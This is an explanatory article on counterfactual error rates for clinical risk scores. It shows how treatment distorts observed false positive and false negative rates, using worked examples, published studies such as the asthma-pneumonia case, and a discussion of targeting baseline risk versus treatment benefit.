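# Counterfactual error rates in clinical risk prediction: scoring a model against outcomes without treatment

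## Error rates of a risk score, with and without treatment

A clinical risk score estimates, usually as a probability, how likely a patient is to have a bad outcome, such as a heart attack within ten years or death within thirty days of admission to hospital. Doctors use these scores to decide whom to treat. To find out how often a score errs, researchers compare its predictions with what later happened to the patients. Treatment complicates this comparison, because many of the patients who looked most at risk will have received it, and some of them will have done well as a result. Counterfactual error rates are based on comparing the predictions with the outcome each patient would have had without treatment. For patients who were treated, that outcome never happened, so researchers have to infer it from other patients.

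### From a score to a flag

A probability does not settle what a doctor should do. Someone has to choose a cutoff, above which a patient counts as high risk and becomes a candidate for treatment. The cutoff turns the score into a flag, S, which equals 1 for a patient whose score exceeds the cutoff and 0 for everyone else. (Some rules also flag a score that falls exactly on the cutoff.)

In cholesterol treatment, for example, committees had to choose the levels of risk at which doctors offer or consider drugs. Under *Quality statement 3* (2015) from NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, doctors offer a statin to adults whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is 10% or more. The American thresholds are lower, though not strictly comparable because the two countries calculate risk with different equations. According to the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026),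 doctors can consider drug treatment at a ten-year risk of 3% to just under 5%, and should consider it from 5% to just under 10%.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the choice of cutoff should rest on medical grounds, namely the harm of each kind of mistake. A 10% cutoff means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for every intervention on a patient who has the condition, and a 5% cutoff means accepting up to nineteen. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between an advanced and a conservative operation. The cutoffs considered reasonable by the clinicians they consulted, who came from several countries, ranged from 5% to 40%.

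At the commonly recommended 10%, ADNEX sorted 894 women as follows:

| | Tumour malignant (Y = 1) | Tumour benign (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (S = 1) | 414 true positives | 164 false positives |
| Not flagged (S = 0) | 20 false negatives | 296 true negatives |

Two error rates come out of such a table, and Elkahwagy, Kiriacos and Mansour (2024), in *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies*, give the standard formulas. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the condition whom the model flagged:

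FPR = P(S=1 | Y=0) = false positives / (false positives + true negatives) = 164 / 460, or about 36%.

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the condition whom the model failed to flag:

FNR = P(S=0 | Y=1) = false negatives / (false negatives + true positives) = 20 / 434, or about 5%.

The vertical bar means "given that", and the condition to its right defines the group over which the rate is calculated. The FPR is the share of women with benign tumours who were flagged. It is easy to confuse with the share of flags that were wrong, which is 164 out of 578, or about 28%. The FPR and FNR also depend on the model's cutoff. Raising the cutoff flags fewer women, so the FPR cannot rise and the FNR cannot fall.

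ADNEX is a convenient example because the tumour was already malignant or benign when the model made its prediction, and the choice of operation could not change that. When a score predicts a future event, someone can act on the patient's risk before the event and may change the outcome. Prompting such action is usually the purpose of the score.

### Two potential outcomes for each patient

Statisticians handle this by giving every patient two outcomes instead of one. Let D equal 1 if the patient received the treatment that the score is meant to guide, and 0 if not. Let Y^0 be the outcome the patient would have if left untreated and Y^1 the outcome the same patient would have under treatment, with 1 standing for the bad event and 0 for its absence. These are the patient's potential outcomes. The recorded outcome, Y, is whichever of them the treatment decision brought about:

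Y = D × Y^1 + (1 − D) × Y^0.

If D is 0, Y equals Y^0. If D is 1, Y equals Y^1, and Y^0 is never known. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person at the same time, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference.

A hypothetical patient is admitted to hospital with pneumonia. The patient's predicted risk of death within thirty days is 30%, above the hospital's cutoff of 20%, so the patient is flagged (S = 1). The doctors start intensive treatment (D = 1) and the patient recovers (Y = 0). An evaluator who fills in the two-by-two table from the record counts this as a false positive, because the patient was flagged but had no bad outcome.

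When a flagged patient is treated and survives, the hospital's record can't show whether the flag was a mistake. The flag was a false alarm if the patient would have recovered anyway (Y^0 = 0), and it was correct if the patient would have died without the treatment (Y^0 = 1). The record is the same in both cases, and more careful record-keeping would not help, because the outcome without treatment never happened.

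There are four kinds of patient, one for each combination of Y^0 and Y^1. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) sorts people this way in a study of bail decisions, where the intervention is cash bail and the bad outcome is a new arrest. The labels below are from that paper.

| Type | Y^0 (untreated) | Y^1 (treated) | If the score flagged this patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | False alarm |
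| Preventable | 1 | 0 | Correct |
| Backlash | 0 | 1 | False alarm |
| Hopeless | 1 | 1 | Correct |

The pneumonia patient was either "safe" or "preventable". Similarly, a treated patient who does badly may be either "hopeless" or "backlash", meaning that the treatment itself harmed them. For an untreated patient, the recorded outcome is Y^0, so the evaluator can mark the flag right or wrong directly.

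The last column depends only on Y^0 because the score is read as a forecast of what happens if nobody intervenes, which is how Imai and colleagues describe risk scores in both medicine and criminal justice. Awkwardly, this means a flag in the bottom row counts as correct even though the treatment would not help the patient.

### The counterfactual error rates

Putting Y^0 in the place of Y in the two observed rates gives the counterfactual false positive rate and the counterfactual false negative rate:

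cFPR = P(S=1 | Y^0=0)

cFNR = P(S=0 | Y^0=1)

The cFPR is the share of patients flagged by the score among those who would have been well without treatment. A high cFPR means that the score flags many people for drugs, procedures or hospital stays they could have done without. The cFNR is the share of patients not flagged by the score among those who would have come to harm without treatment. A doctor relying on the score would be most likely to leave these unflagged patients untreated.

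Both rates cover all patients, including those who received treatment. A treated patient who survived but would have died without treatment belongs in the denominator of the cFNR. If nobody received treatment, or if treatment changed nobody's outcome, then Y and Y^0 are equal for every patient and the counterfactual rates equal the observed ones.

A model can produce false positives in this sense even when its risk estimates are correct. Suppose that 100 patients each have a baseline risk (the probability that Y^0 = 1 given what the doctor knows at the time of the prediction) of 12%, and that the score estimates this exactly. With a cutoff of 10%, it flags all 100, and the roughly 88 who would have been well without treatment count as false positives. No score based on the same information could have distinguished them from the other 12, and doctors who use a 10% cutoff have already accepted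 false alarms in roughly that proportion. A cFPR well above zero is therefore normal, and it is mostly useful for comparing models, cutoffs or groups of patients.

### Where the idea came from

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020) proposed these metrics for risk tools in general in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, with child-welfare hotlines as their main application. They defined counterfactual versions of the true positive rate (1 minus the cFNR), the false positive rate, precision and calibration (the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies). In one of their examples, a model predicts which students will fail an exam without a tutor. If the model flags a student who then gets a tutor and passes, that student should not count as a false positive. Three of the same researchers, Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), showed in *Fairness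 in Risk Assessment Instruments* how to adjust an existing tool's flags so that its cFPR and cFNR are nearly equal in two groups of people. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023) then extended the rates to clinical prediction in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, applying them to a COVID-19 model that a health system in the American Midwest had put into use.

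Wastvedt and colleagues describe the two errors as missing patients who need treatment and recommending treatment to patients who do not need it. This is good shorthand as long as "need" means only that the patient would do badly untreated, not that the treatment would work. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023), by the same three authors, adapts the estimates to groups with few patients. In *FairLogue* (2026), Souligne and Subbian translate the 2023 framework from R into Python as part of a toolkit for checking clinical models.

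Medical statisticians arrived at a similar idea separately. *Prediction meets causal inference* includes untreated risk among the things a clinical model might predict, calling this the "hypothetical" strategy because it refers to an imagined world in which the treatment does not exist. An example in the paper is a couple's chance of a natural pregnancy if IVF were not available. Keogh and Van Geloven (2024), in *Prediction Under Interventions*, worked out how to evaluate such predictions when the outcome is the time until an event rather than a yes or no. Other work uses "counterfactual" to mean what would have happened had a patient been of another race or sex, whereas in the cFPR and cFNR only the treatment changes.

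### Notation

Papers in this area use different letters for the same things, which makes their formulas harder to compare. The middle column below gives the symbols used by Mishler and colleagues, which Wastvedt and colleagues kept. The last column gives the letters Coston and colleagues used in 2020.

| Quantity | Symbol | Earlier letter |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment the score is meant to guide (1 if received, 0 if not) | D | T |
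| Flag | S | Ŷ |
| Patient group, such as sex or ethnicity | A | A |
| Covariates: recorded information used to adjust for who received treatment | X | X (may include A) |
| Propensity score | π | π |
| Outcome model | μ0 | ŝ0 (its estimate) |

The letter A stands for the treatment in *Prediction meets causal inference* and for the patient group in the papers on fairness. S always means the yes-or-no flag, not the underlying probability. The covariates X can differ from the inputs to the score. An evaluator can include in X laboratory results or nursing notes that the model never used, if they help explain why some patients received treatment and others did not.

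The last two rows of the table are functions that the evaluator has to estimate from the records. The propensity score is the probability that a patient with given characteristics received treatment:

π = P(D=1 | A, X, S).

The flag appears on the right because doctors may have seen it and acted on it. The outcome model is the expected outcome among untreated patients with those same characteristics, which for a yes-or-no event is simply the proportion who had it:

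μ0 = E[Y | A, X, S, D=0].

Both μ0 and π help an evaluator account for treated patients, such as the pneumonia patient, whose outcomes without treatment are unknown. With μ0, the evaluator uses similar untreated patients to estimate how likely a treated patient was to do badly without treatment. With π, the evaluator gives extra weight to untreated patients of a kind that doctors usually treat, so that they stand in for the treated ones. Both methods work only under three assumptions about how treatment decisions relate to outcomes: consistency, ignorability and positivity.

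## How treatment biases the observed error rates

An invented example specifies the untreated risks, so readers can calculate both the observed and the counterfactual error rates and see how much they differ.

### A thousand invented patients

A hospital sees 1,000 patients with the same disease, 300 severe cases and 700 mild. A risk score flags 300 patients, most of them severe cases. Doctors treat 250 of the 1,000, favouring patients who are severely ill or flagged. The treatment prevents 80% of the bad events that would otherwise happen and causes none. Within each row of the table below, patients who receive treatment would have the same risk without it as those who do not receive it.

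| Patients | Number | Untreated risk | Treated | Events if nobody were treated (Y^0 = 1) | Events prevented | Events recorded (Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, flagged | 200 | 60% | 150 | 120 | 72 | 48 |
| Severe, not flagged | 100 | 40% | 50 | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| Mild, flagged | 100 | 30% | 50 | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Mild, not flagged | 600 | 5% | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 22% | 250 | 220 | 100 | 120 |

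In the top row, 150 patients receive treatment, and 90 of them (60%) would have had the event without it. Treatment prevents 72 of those events, and the other 18 still happen. Another 30 events occur among the 50 untreated patients, for a total of 48 recorded events.

Someone who knew Y^0 for all 1,000 patients could calculate the true cFNR and cFPR. An evaluator with only the hospital's records could try to approximate them by using the recorded outcomes of either all the patients or only the untreated ones.

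| | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| True counterfactual rates | 70 / 220 = 31.8% | 150 / 780 = 19.2% |
| Recorded outcomes, all 1,000 patients | 54 / 120 = 45.0% | 234 / 880 = 26.6% |
| Recorded outcomes, 750 untreated patients only | 50 / 95 = 52.6% | 55 / 655 = 8.4% |

The score and its flags are the same in all three rows. When all the records are used, the score's miss rate and false alarm rate both look worse than they are. When only the untreated patients are used, the score seems to miss more than half of those who come to harm and to raise very few false alarms.

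### Which way the bias runs

Treatment prevents the event in 100 patients, who are then counted as non-events. The score had correctly flagged 84 of them, and those flags now count as false positives, which raises the false positive rate from 150 out of 780 to 234 out of 880. The false negative rate also rises, from 70 out of 220 to 54 out of 120, because treatment removes 84 flagged patients from the event group but only 16 whom the score missed.

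The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let N1 be the number of patients with Y^0 = 1, N0 the number with Y^0 = 0, m the number of events that treatment prevents, and f the share of those prevented events that belong to flagged patients. Then

FPR = (N0 × cFPR + m × f) / (N0 + m)

FNR = (N1 × cFNR − m × (1 − f)) / (N1 − m)

The observed FPR is a weighted average of cFPR and f, so it exceeds cFPR whenever f does. The observed FNR is what remains after m patients have left the event column. It exceeds cFNR if the unflagged share of those patients, 1 − f, is smaller than cFNR. In the example f is 84%, far above the cFPR of 19.2%, and 1 − f is 16%, well below the cFNR of 31.8%. Both observed rates are therefore too high. (If the treatment also harmed some patients, their events would move in the opposite direction and the formulas would need another term.)

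For this score, the observed FPR and FNR are both too high when f is above about 68% (1 minus the cFNR). When f is between 19% and 68%, the FPR is too high but the FNR is too low. When f is below 19%, both are too low, so the score looks more accurate than it is.

If doctors chose whom to treat at random and the treatment worked equally well for everyone, f would be 68%. The observed FNR would then be correct, but the observed FPR would still be too high. Randomising treatment therefore does not by itself make the recorded outcomes of all patients safe to use.

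The bias reverses if doctors treat all 100 of the severe patients whom the score failed to flag, and nobody else. Without treatment, 40 of them would have had the event, and treatment prevents 32 of those events. All 32 belong to unflagged patients, so f is zero. The records count these 32 patients as true negatives, although they are among the score's 70 misses. The observed FNR therefore drops to 38 out of 188, or 20.2%, and the FPR to 150 out of 812, or 18.5%.

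### Asthma and pneumonia

A well-known pneumonia project ran into this problem in the mid-1990s. It aimed to predict each patient's probability of death so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the methods being tested produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually admitted these patients directly to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

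The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC, also called the c-index, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the event received a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not.) The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They could have corrected that error, but they could not tell what similar errors the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression for use on patients.

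Two decades later, Caruana's team trained a new, readable model on 14,199 patients from the project, about 11% of whom had died. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The team suspected that patients with these other two conditions had also received earlier or more aggressive care. In a talk, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma often seek care sooner. If so, some of their advantage may come from arriving early rather than from hospital treatment.

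Checking the model against recorded deaths would not have exposed the problem, because patients with asthma did die less often under the care they were getting. An unflagged asthma patient who survived in intensive care counts as a true negative, as do the 32 rescued patients in the invented hospital. Such a patient would have been in danger if a hospital had acted on the low score and sent them home.

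Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, use the term risk "under current care" for what a model predicts when its developers ignore treatment started during follow-up. The prediction holds only as long as doctors keep treating patients as they did in the data. One of the paper's examples is QRISK3, which British general practitioners use to decide whether to offer statins. Its developers ignored the fact that some patients started statins during the ten years of follow-up. A patient can therefore have a low score because similar patients later started statins, and a score that is low for this reason does not justify withholding the drug.

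### Leaving out the treated patients

Discarding the treated patients leaves only patients whose recorded outcome is Y^0, but it makes the sample unrepresentative. In the invented hospital, 750 patients remain. They include only 100 of the 300 whom the score flagged, compared with 650 of the 700 whom it did not flag.

Excluding treated patients removes many flagged ones, so flags become rarer in both outcome groups. Of the 780 patients who would have been well without treatment, 125 are excluded, 95 of whom were flagged, so the FPR falls. Of the 220 who would have come to harm, 125 are excluded, 105 of whom were flagged, so the FNR rises. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) describes the choice as one between outcome bias, which comes from using everyone's records, and selection bias, which comes from using only untreated patients'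 records. Selection bias can be the larger of the two. In the example, it leaves both rates further from the truth than if the evaluator had ignored treatment altogether.

Untreated patients can differ greatly from treated patients with otherwise the same entries in a risk calculator, as an example from van Geloven and colleagues shows. PREDICT, a model of five-year cardiovascular risk based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, includes whether the patient takes blood pressure medication. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes, has a systolic pressure of 120 and takes the medication, it gives a risk of 15%. If only the medication entry is changed to "no", the risk is 11%. The medication itself is unlikely to be causing the higher risk. People who take it tend to have a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk and which the model does not include. A model built only on people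 not taking the medication would also put her risk at about 11%, because that group is healthier.

How much doctors know about each patient can also bias the observed error rates. Coston and colleagues point out that call workers in child welfare are more likely to open an investigation when the alleged perpetrator has a history of abuse. Those cases come with longer files, so a model may find it easier to tell high risk from low among them than among uninvestigated cases. Testing the model only on uninvestigated cases would then make it look worse than it is.

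Dropping treated patients works if treatment was random, as in a trial, because the untreated are then a fair sample of everyone, but it wastes data. Chen and colleagues used a trial at the University of Michigan's hospital that randomly chose which discharged patients received a check-in phone call. They tested whether a newer model predicted readmission better than LACE, the hospital's existing index. Using only the patients who weren't called, the trial needed more than 1,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the newer model's advantage. It needed only 200 with a method that also used data from the patients who were called.

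### Both shortcuts in simulated data

Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017), in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, measured both biases in simulations. They simulated 1,000 untreated patients, about 20% of whom had the event, and used them to build a model of untreated risk. They then tested the model on another 1,000 similar simulated patients, at first with nobody treated. Next they gave half of these patients a treatment that halved the odds of the event and tested the model again, once on all the patients and once on only the untreated ones. They repeated this procedure 10,000 times in each of fifteen scenarios, varying who received treatment, how many did and how well it worked.

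They reported the c-index and the ratio of observed to expected events, which is 1 if as many events happen as the model predicts. The table gives averages for five of the scenarios.

| Who received treatment | c-index: nobody treated | All records | Treated dropped | Observed/expected: nobody treated | All records | Treated dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random half | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
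| Mostly higher-risk patients | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| The same, with treatment more effective at higher risk | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 1.01 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Nearly everyone with a risk above 18% | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.01 |
| Mostly higher-risk patients, with a strong risk factor missing from the records | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.39 |

Using all the records made the model seem to overestimate risk in every scenario, including the one with random treatment. In the most extreme case, where three-quarters of patients received a stronger treatment, only 49% of the predicted events happened, even though the model's predictions of untreated risk were correct for all of these patients.

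Excluding the treated patients returns the ratio of observed to expected events to about 1 in most scenarios, but it leaves few high-risk patients to check the predictions on. When doctors treated nearly everyone above a threshold, the c-index stayed at 0.60 instead of recovering to 0.67. The last row, where something missing from the records influenced the doctors, is the most worrying because real records often have such gaps. In that scenario, the untreated patients had only 39% of the events the model predicted for them, so excluding the treated made the model look much worse than ignoring treatment did. Pajouheshnia and colleagues recommend reweighting the remaining patients when treatment is not random, but reweighting also failed in this scenario.

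In most of these scenarios, dropping treated patients lowers the c-index by only 0.02, but the error rates at a particular cutoff can be much further off. For a yes-or-no flag, the c-index is the average of 1 − FNR and 1 − FPR. In the invented hospital, leaving out the treated patients lowers it from its true value of 0.74 to 0.69. The same omission makes the FNR 21 percentage points too high and the FPR 11 points too low, and these errors partly cancel in the c-index.

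Many published evaluations do not report who received treatment, so it is hard to say how often they have this bias. *Treatment use in prognostic model research* (2017), a review of cardiovascular studies, found that they rarely covered all relevant treatments and hardly ever acknowledged changes in treatment.

### After a hospital starts using the score

So far we have taken the doctors' decisions in the data as fixed. But once a hospital starts using a score, the flags themselves prompt treatment, and f rises.

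Suppose the invented hospital had treated nobody before it adopted the score. Its observed error rates would have been the true ones, an FNR of 31.8% and an FPR of 19.2%. Now the doctors treat all 300 flagged patients and no one else, which prevents 120 of the 150 events that would have occurred in this group. The records show 100 events, 70 of them in unflagged patients, so the observed FNR is 70%. The observed FPR is 270 out of 900, or 30%. The share of flagged patients who have an event falls from one half to one in ten. If the treatment never failed, every remaining event would be in an unflagged patient, so the observed FNR would reach 100% and the score would appear useless or worse, even though it had helped to prevent 150 events.

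*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen on a ward. A model warns that a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. The doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure holds. When someone later compares the predictions with the outcomes, the model seems to overestimate risk, clinicians lose trust in it, and the hospital may stop using it.

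Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated the effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When the probability of treatment rose by 0.16 and the model's predictions did not change, the observed sensitivity (1 minus the FNR) was off by about 40% of its true value, and the share of flags that proved correct was off by about 65%. The share of unflagged patients who stay well is not biased, provided that the model influences doctors only through its alerts. In the invented hospital this share is 90% both before and after the score is introduced, since nobody treats the unflagged patients in either period.

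When a model seems to be getting worse, people usually retrain it on newer data, but those data include patients whose events were prevented by treatment. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a simulation of this by researchers at Mount Sinai and the University of Michigan, using 130,000 critical care admissions. Retraining could help at first and then lead to further decline. The pneumonia project suggests one way this could happen, since a model trained on patients whom doctors have rescued will rate similar patients as low-risk.

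Some scores lead doctors to withhold treatment, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital does not offer ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure has a predicted chance of 9%, so he or she does not get ECMO and dies. The prediction looks accurate, and after retraining on such deaths, the model predicts that similar patients have no chance of survival. In the formulas, all the prevented deaths are now among patients the score did not flag, so f is zero and both observed error rates are too low.

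A fall in measured performance can therefore mean that a model has helped patients or that it has harmed them. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) showed this for a simple case in which a model uses one yes-or-no characteristic to select high-risk patients for treatment. If the hospital previously treated nobody, a lower AUC after deployment means that the high-risk patients have benefited. If it previously treated everybody, a lower AUC means that the low-risk patients have lost a treatment that was helping them.

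A model's measured performance can also decline for reasons other than treatment. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation and found that the predicted probabilities of all four drifted away from the observed frequencies. The drift was associated mainly with changes in workflow, such as missing or late data, and less with changes in the patient population. The study measured the systems' performance but not patient outcomes, so it does not show how much of the decline came from events that doctors had prevented.

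## Deciding whether untreated risk is the right target

Counterfactual error rates measure how well a score identifies patients who would do badly without treatment. Doctors use the score to decide whom to treat, but some high-risk patients have little to gain from treatment. The usual argument for targeting untreated risk depends on an assumption about how treatments work, and an evaluator should check that assumption before calculating the error rates.

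### From baseline risk to a treatment threshold

The argument runs as follows:

1. Doctors should give a treatment to the patients who gain most from it.
2. The treatment cuts every patient's risk by the same proportion.
3. So doctors should give it to the patients with the highest baseline risk.

A patient's gain is the risk without treatment minus the risk with it. The relative risk, RR, is the treated risk divided by the untreated risk. If RR is the same for everyone, then

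gain = baseline risk − (RR × baseline risk) = baseline risk × (1 − RR)

With a risk ratio (RR) of 0.75, treatment lowers a 40% baseline risk by 10 percentage points and a 4% baseline risk by 1 point. Since 1 − RR is the same for everyone, ranking patients by baseline risk also ranks them by how much treatment lowers their risk.

Treatment has a burden too, such as side effects, cost and inconvenience. Suppose a patient thinks the burden is as bad as an extra 0.02 of risk, and so would accept the treatment only if it lowered the risk by more than 2 percentage points. Treatment is then worthwhile if

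baseline risk × 0.25 > 0.02, or baseline risk > 0.02 / 0.25 = 8%

The threshold is sensitive to the relative risk. It would be about 13% at a relative risk of 0.85 and just under 6% at 0.65.

These numbers also determine how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Treating someone who would have been well anyway causes a loss of 0.02. Failing to treat someone who would have had the event gives up a one-in-four chance of preventing it but avoids the burden, so the net loss is 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23. A miss is therefore 11.5 times as bad as a false alarm, the same as the ratio of 92% to 8%. Van Calster and colleagues describe this trade-off between unnecessary and necessary interventions.

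Coston and colleagues distinguish between tools that find the riskiest cases and tools that find the cases most responsive to intervention, and their metrics are mainly meant for the first kind. Child welfare agencies, for example, must respond whenever they have good reason to suspect that a child is in danger, whether or not an investigation is likely to help. An organisation with this kind of duty can target untreated risk without assuming anything about relative risks.

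### When the relative effect varies

The second premise is a biological claim that can be false. Suppose treatment lowers one patient's risk from 40% to 38% and another's from 20% to 10%. A doctor who prioritizes patients by baseline risk would treat the first patient, whose risk falls by 2 percentage points, before the second, whose risk falls by 10.

The invented hospital shows how this can affect a comparison between scores. Its treatment prevents 80% of events in every kind of patient, so the second premise holds. Suppose a rival score flags all 300 severe cases and nobody else, and the doctors treat exactly the patients flagged by whichever score they use. The last row of the table changes only the treatment's effect in severe cases, where it prevents 10% of events instead of 80%.

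| | Original score | Rival score |
|---|---|---|
| cFNR | 70 / 220 = 31.8% | 60 / 220 = 27.3% |
| cFPR | 150 / 780 = 19.2% | 140 / 780 = 17.9% |
| Events prevented, treatment equally effective for all | 120 | 128 |
| Events prevented, treatment weak in severe cases | 36 | 16 |

The rival has a lower cFNR and cFPR than the original score. When the treatment works equally well for everyone, the rival also prevents more events. When severe cases respond poorly, it prevents fewer than half as many events as the original. Its error rates are still lower in that case because neither rate depends on what happens under treatment.

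Even when a treatment has a constant effect, the patients with the highest untreated risk may not benefit most, depending on the scale on which the effect is constant. Many studies report odds ratios, where the odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk. A treatment that halves everyone's odds lowers a risk of 20% to 11%, a risk of 60% to 43% and a risk of 90% to 82%. The reduction in risk is largest for patients with a baseline risk of about 59% and shrinks above that. This hardly matters for preventive drugs, because few candidates have risks that high, but it could matter in intensive care.

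Using a single threshold also assumes that the burden of treatment is the same for everyone. If frail patients have both the highest risks and the worst side effects, doctors who follow it will treat some people who would be better off untreated.

### High risk and high benefit in blood pressure trials

*Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach versus conventional high-risk approach* (Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa, 2023) is the best-known comparison of choosing patients by expected benefit with choosing them by risk. It combined two trials that randomly assigned 10,672 people to a systolic blood pressure target of under 120 or under 140 mmHg. It then used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that looks for groups in which a treatment has different effects, to estimate how much the stricter target would lower each person's risk of a cardiovascular event over three years. The "high-benefit"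 strategy treats everyone with an estimated gain above zero, while the "high-risk" strategy treats everyone whose systolic pressure is at least 130 mmHg.

The average gain among the people selected was 9.36 percentage points under the high-benefit strategy and 1.65 under the high-risk one. The forest estimated a gain above zero for about 79% of the people with a pressure of 130 or more, so the high-risk strategy would also treat many people with no estimated gain.

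But the figure of 9.36 points is hard to believe. Over the three years, 9.3% of participants with the ordinary target had an event, compared with 7.7% of those with the stricter target, so the average gain was 1.6 points. The high-benefit group contained 80% of participants. If they gained 9.36 points on average, the stricter target must have raised the other 20%'s risk by about 30 points for the overall average to be 1.6. More likely, the forest fitted some chance differences as if they were real. One of the study's own calibration checks also suggests this, since it implies that gains varied only about half as much between patients as the forest estimated.

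Blood pressure is also a poor stand-in for baseline risk. When Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa instead selected people with a ten-year cardiovascular risk of at least 20% on the Framingham score, the average gain was 2.2 points, somewhat above the 1.6 for all participants. This is the direction the baseline-risk argument predicts. In *Blood pressure-lowering treatment strategies based on cardiovascular risk versus blood pressure* (2018), Karmali, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues pooled data on individual trial participants and concluded that predicted cardiovascular risk is a good guide to blood pressure treatment for people at moderate to high risk.

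*The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025), a review by one of the approach's originators, gives examples on both sides. In an Oregon experiment that gave low-income residents public health insurance, blood pressure improved among people who had previously spent little or nothing on healthcare. Depression fell most among older people who already had extensive health problems, which fits the baseline-risk argument better. In British and Japanese data, people with a high genetic risk of heart and metabolic disease were not generally the most harmed by obesity or smoking. These examples show that the people at highest risk don't always benefit most from treatment, but there are too few of them to establish how often this happens.

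### Why effects are harder to estimate than risks

Defenders of risk scores can argue that doctors would rank patients by benefit if they could measure it reliably. Suppose a trial subgroup has 1,000 participants, half of them treated, and the risk is 5% without treatment and 4% with it. The standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 1 percentage point for the untreated risk and 1.3 points for the benefit. The untreated risk is five times its standard error, so the estimate is usable, but the benefit of 1 point is smaller than its standard error. Determining whether one subgroup benefits more than another is harder still.

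According to *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, a review of trials, most reports still compare subgroups one characteristic at a time, such as men with women, although guidelines have long warned that such comparisons often produce false findings and miss real differences. Models that use many characteristics at once need penalties that shrink the estimated differences in treatment effect to limit overfitting, according to *Estimating individualized treatment effects from randomized controlled trials*. At a workshop covered in the National Academy of Medicine's *Caring for the Individual Patient* (2019), the biostatistician Frank Harrell said that machine-learning methods may need ten times as many patients as ordinary regression.

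A widely used compromise comes from the PATH statement, a set of guidelines on predicting how treatment effects vary between patients. The statement distinguishes "risk modelling", which combines each patient's baseline risk with one relative effect for everybody, from "effect modelling", which lets the relative effect depend on the patient's characteristics. *Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses*, which applies the guidelines to a stroke trial, explains that their developers regard baseline risk as a robust predictor of treatment effect and prefer a good risk model from outside the trial if there is one.

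Steyerberg, Kent and van Klaveren (2020), in *Estimating heterogeneity of treatment effect by risk modeling*, applied this approach to 30,510 heart attack patients from a trial of two clot-dissolving drugs. Of the patients given the older drug, streptokinase, 7.3% died, compared with 6.3% of those given the newer one, tPA. Patients given streptokinase count as "untreated" in this comparison. If the relative reduction of about 14% applies to everyone, the newer drug lowers the risk of death by 0.3 percentage points for a patient with a 2% risk and by 2.7 points for a patient with a 20% risk, so the average reduction of 1 point describes neither patient well.

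Risk modelling can also be used outside trials. *A standardized framework for risk-based assessment of treatment effect heterogeneity* compared two kinds of blood pressure drug in three healthcare databases, estimating the effects separately at different levels of predicted risk. For patients at low risk of a heart attack, the choice of drug made almost no difference to any of the three main outcomes.

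So baseline risk is a reasonable default when doctors have no good evidence that the relative effect varies. It is a bad choice when the factors that raise patients' risk also make the treatment less effective, as in the altered hospital, where severe disease does both.

### What a false negative can hide

We also can't tell from untreated risk which patients treatment would save. The group with Y^0 = 1 contains both "preventable" patients, who would do well with treatment, and "hopeless" ones, who would do badly either way. A false negative is a missed opportunity only if the patient is in the preventable group.

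In the original version of the invented hospital, the score misses 70 patients who would have the event without treatment. Treatment would prevent the event in 56 of them. In the version where severe cases respond poorly, treatment would prevent it in only 28 of the 70. The score also has 150 true positives in both versions, but when severe cases respond poorly, treatment would fail for 114 of them.

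Nobody can identify the preventable patients from the records. Patrick Heagerty, a biostatistician at the University of Washington, made this point at the National Academy of Medicine workshop and described two situations where this matters less. If a treatment almost always works, nearly everyone with Y^0 = 1 is preventable, so a doctor needs to know only the untreated risk. If nearly everyone does badly without treatment, as with some cancers, the doctor needs to know only who will do well with treatment. Heagerty also argued that researchers can check predicted gains for groups of patients with similar scores, but not for individuals.

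### Scores that use both potential outcomes

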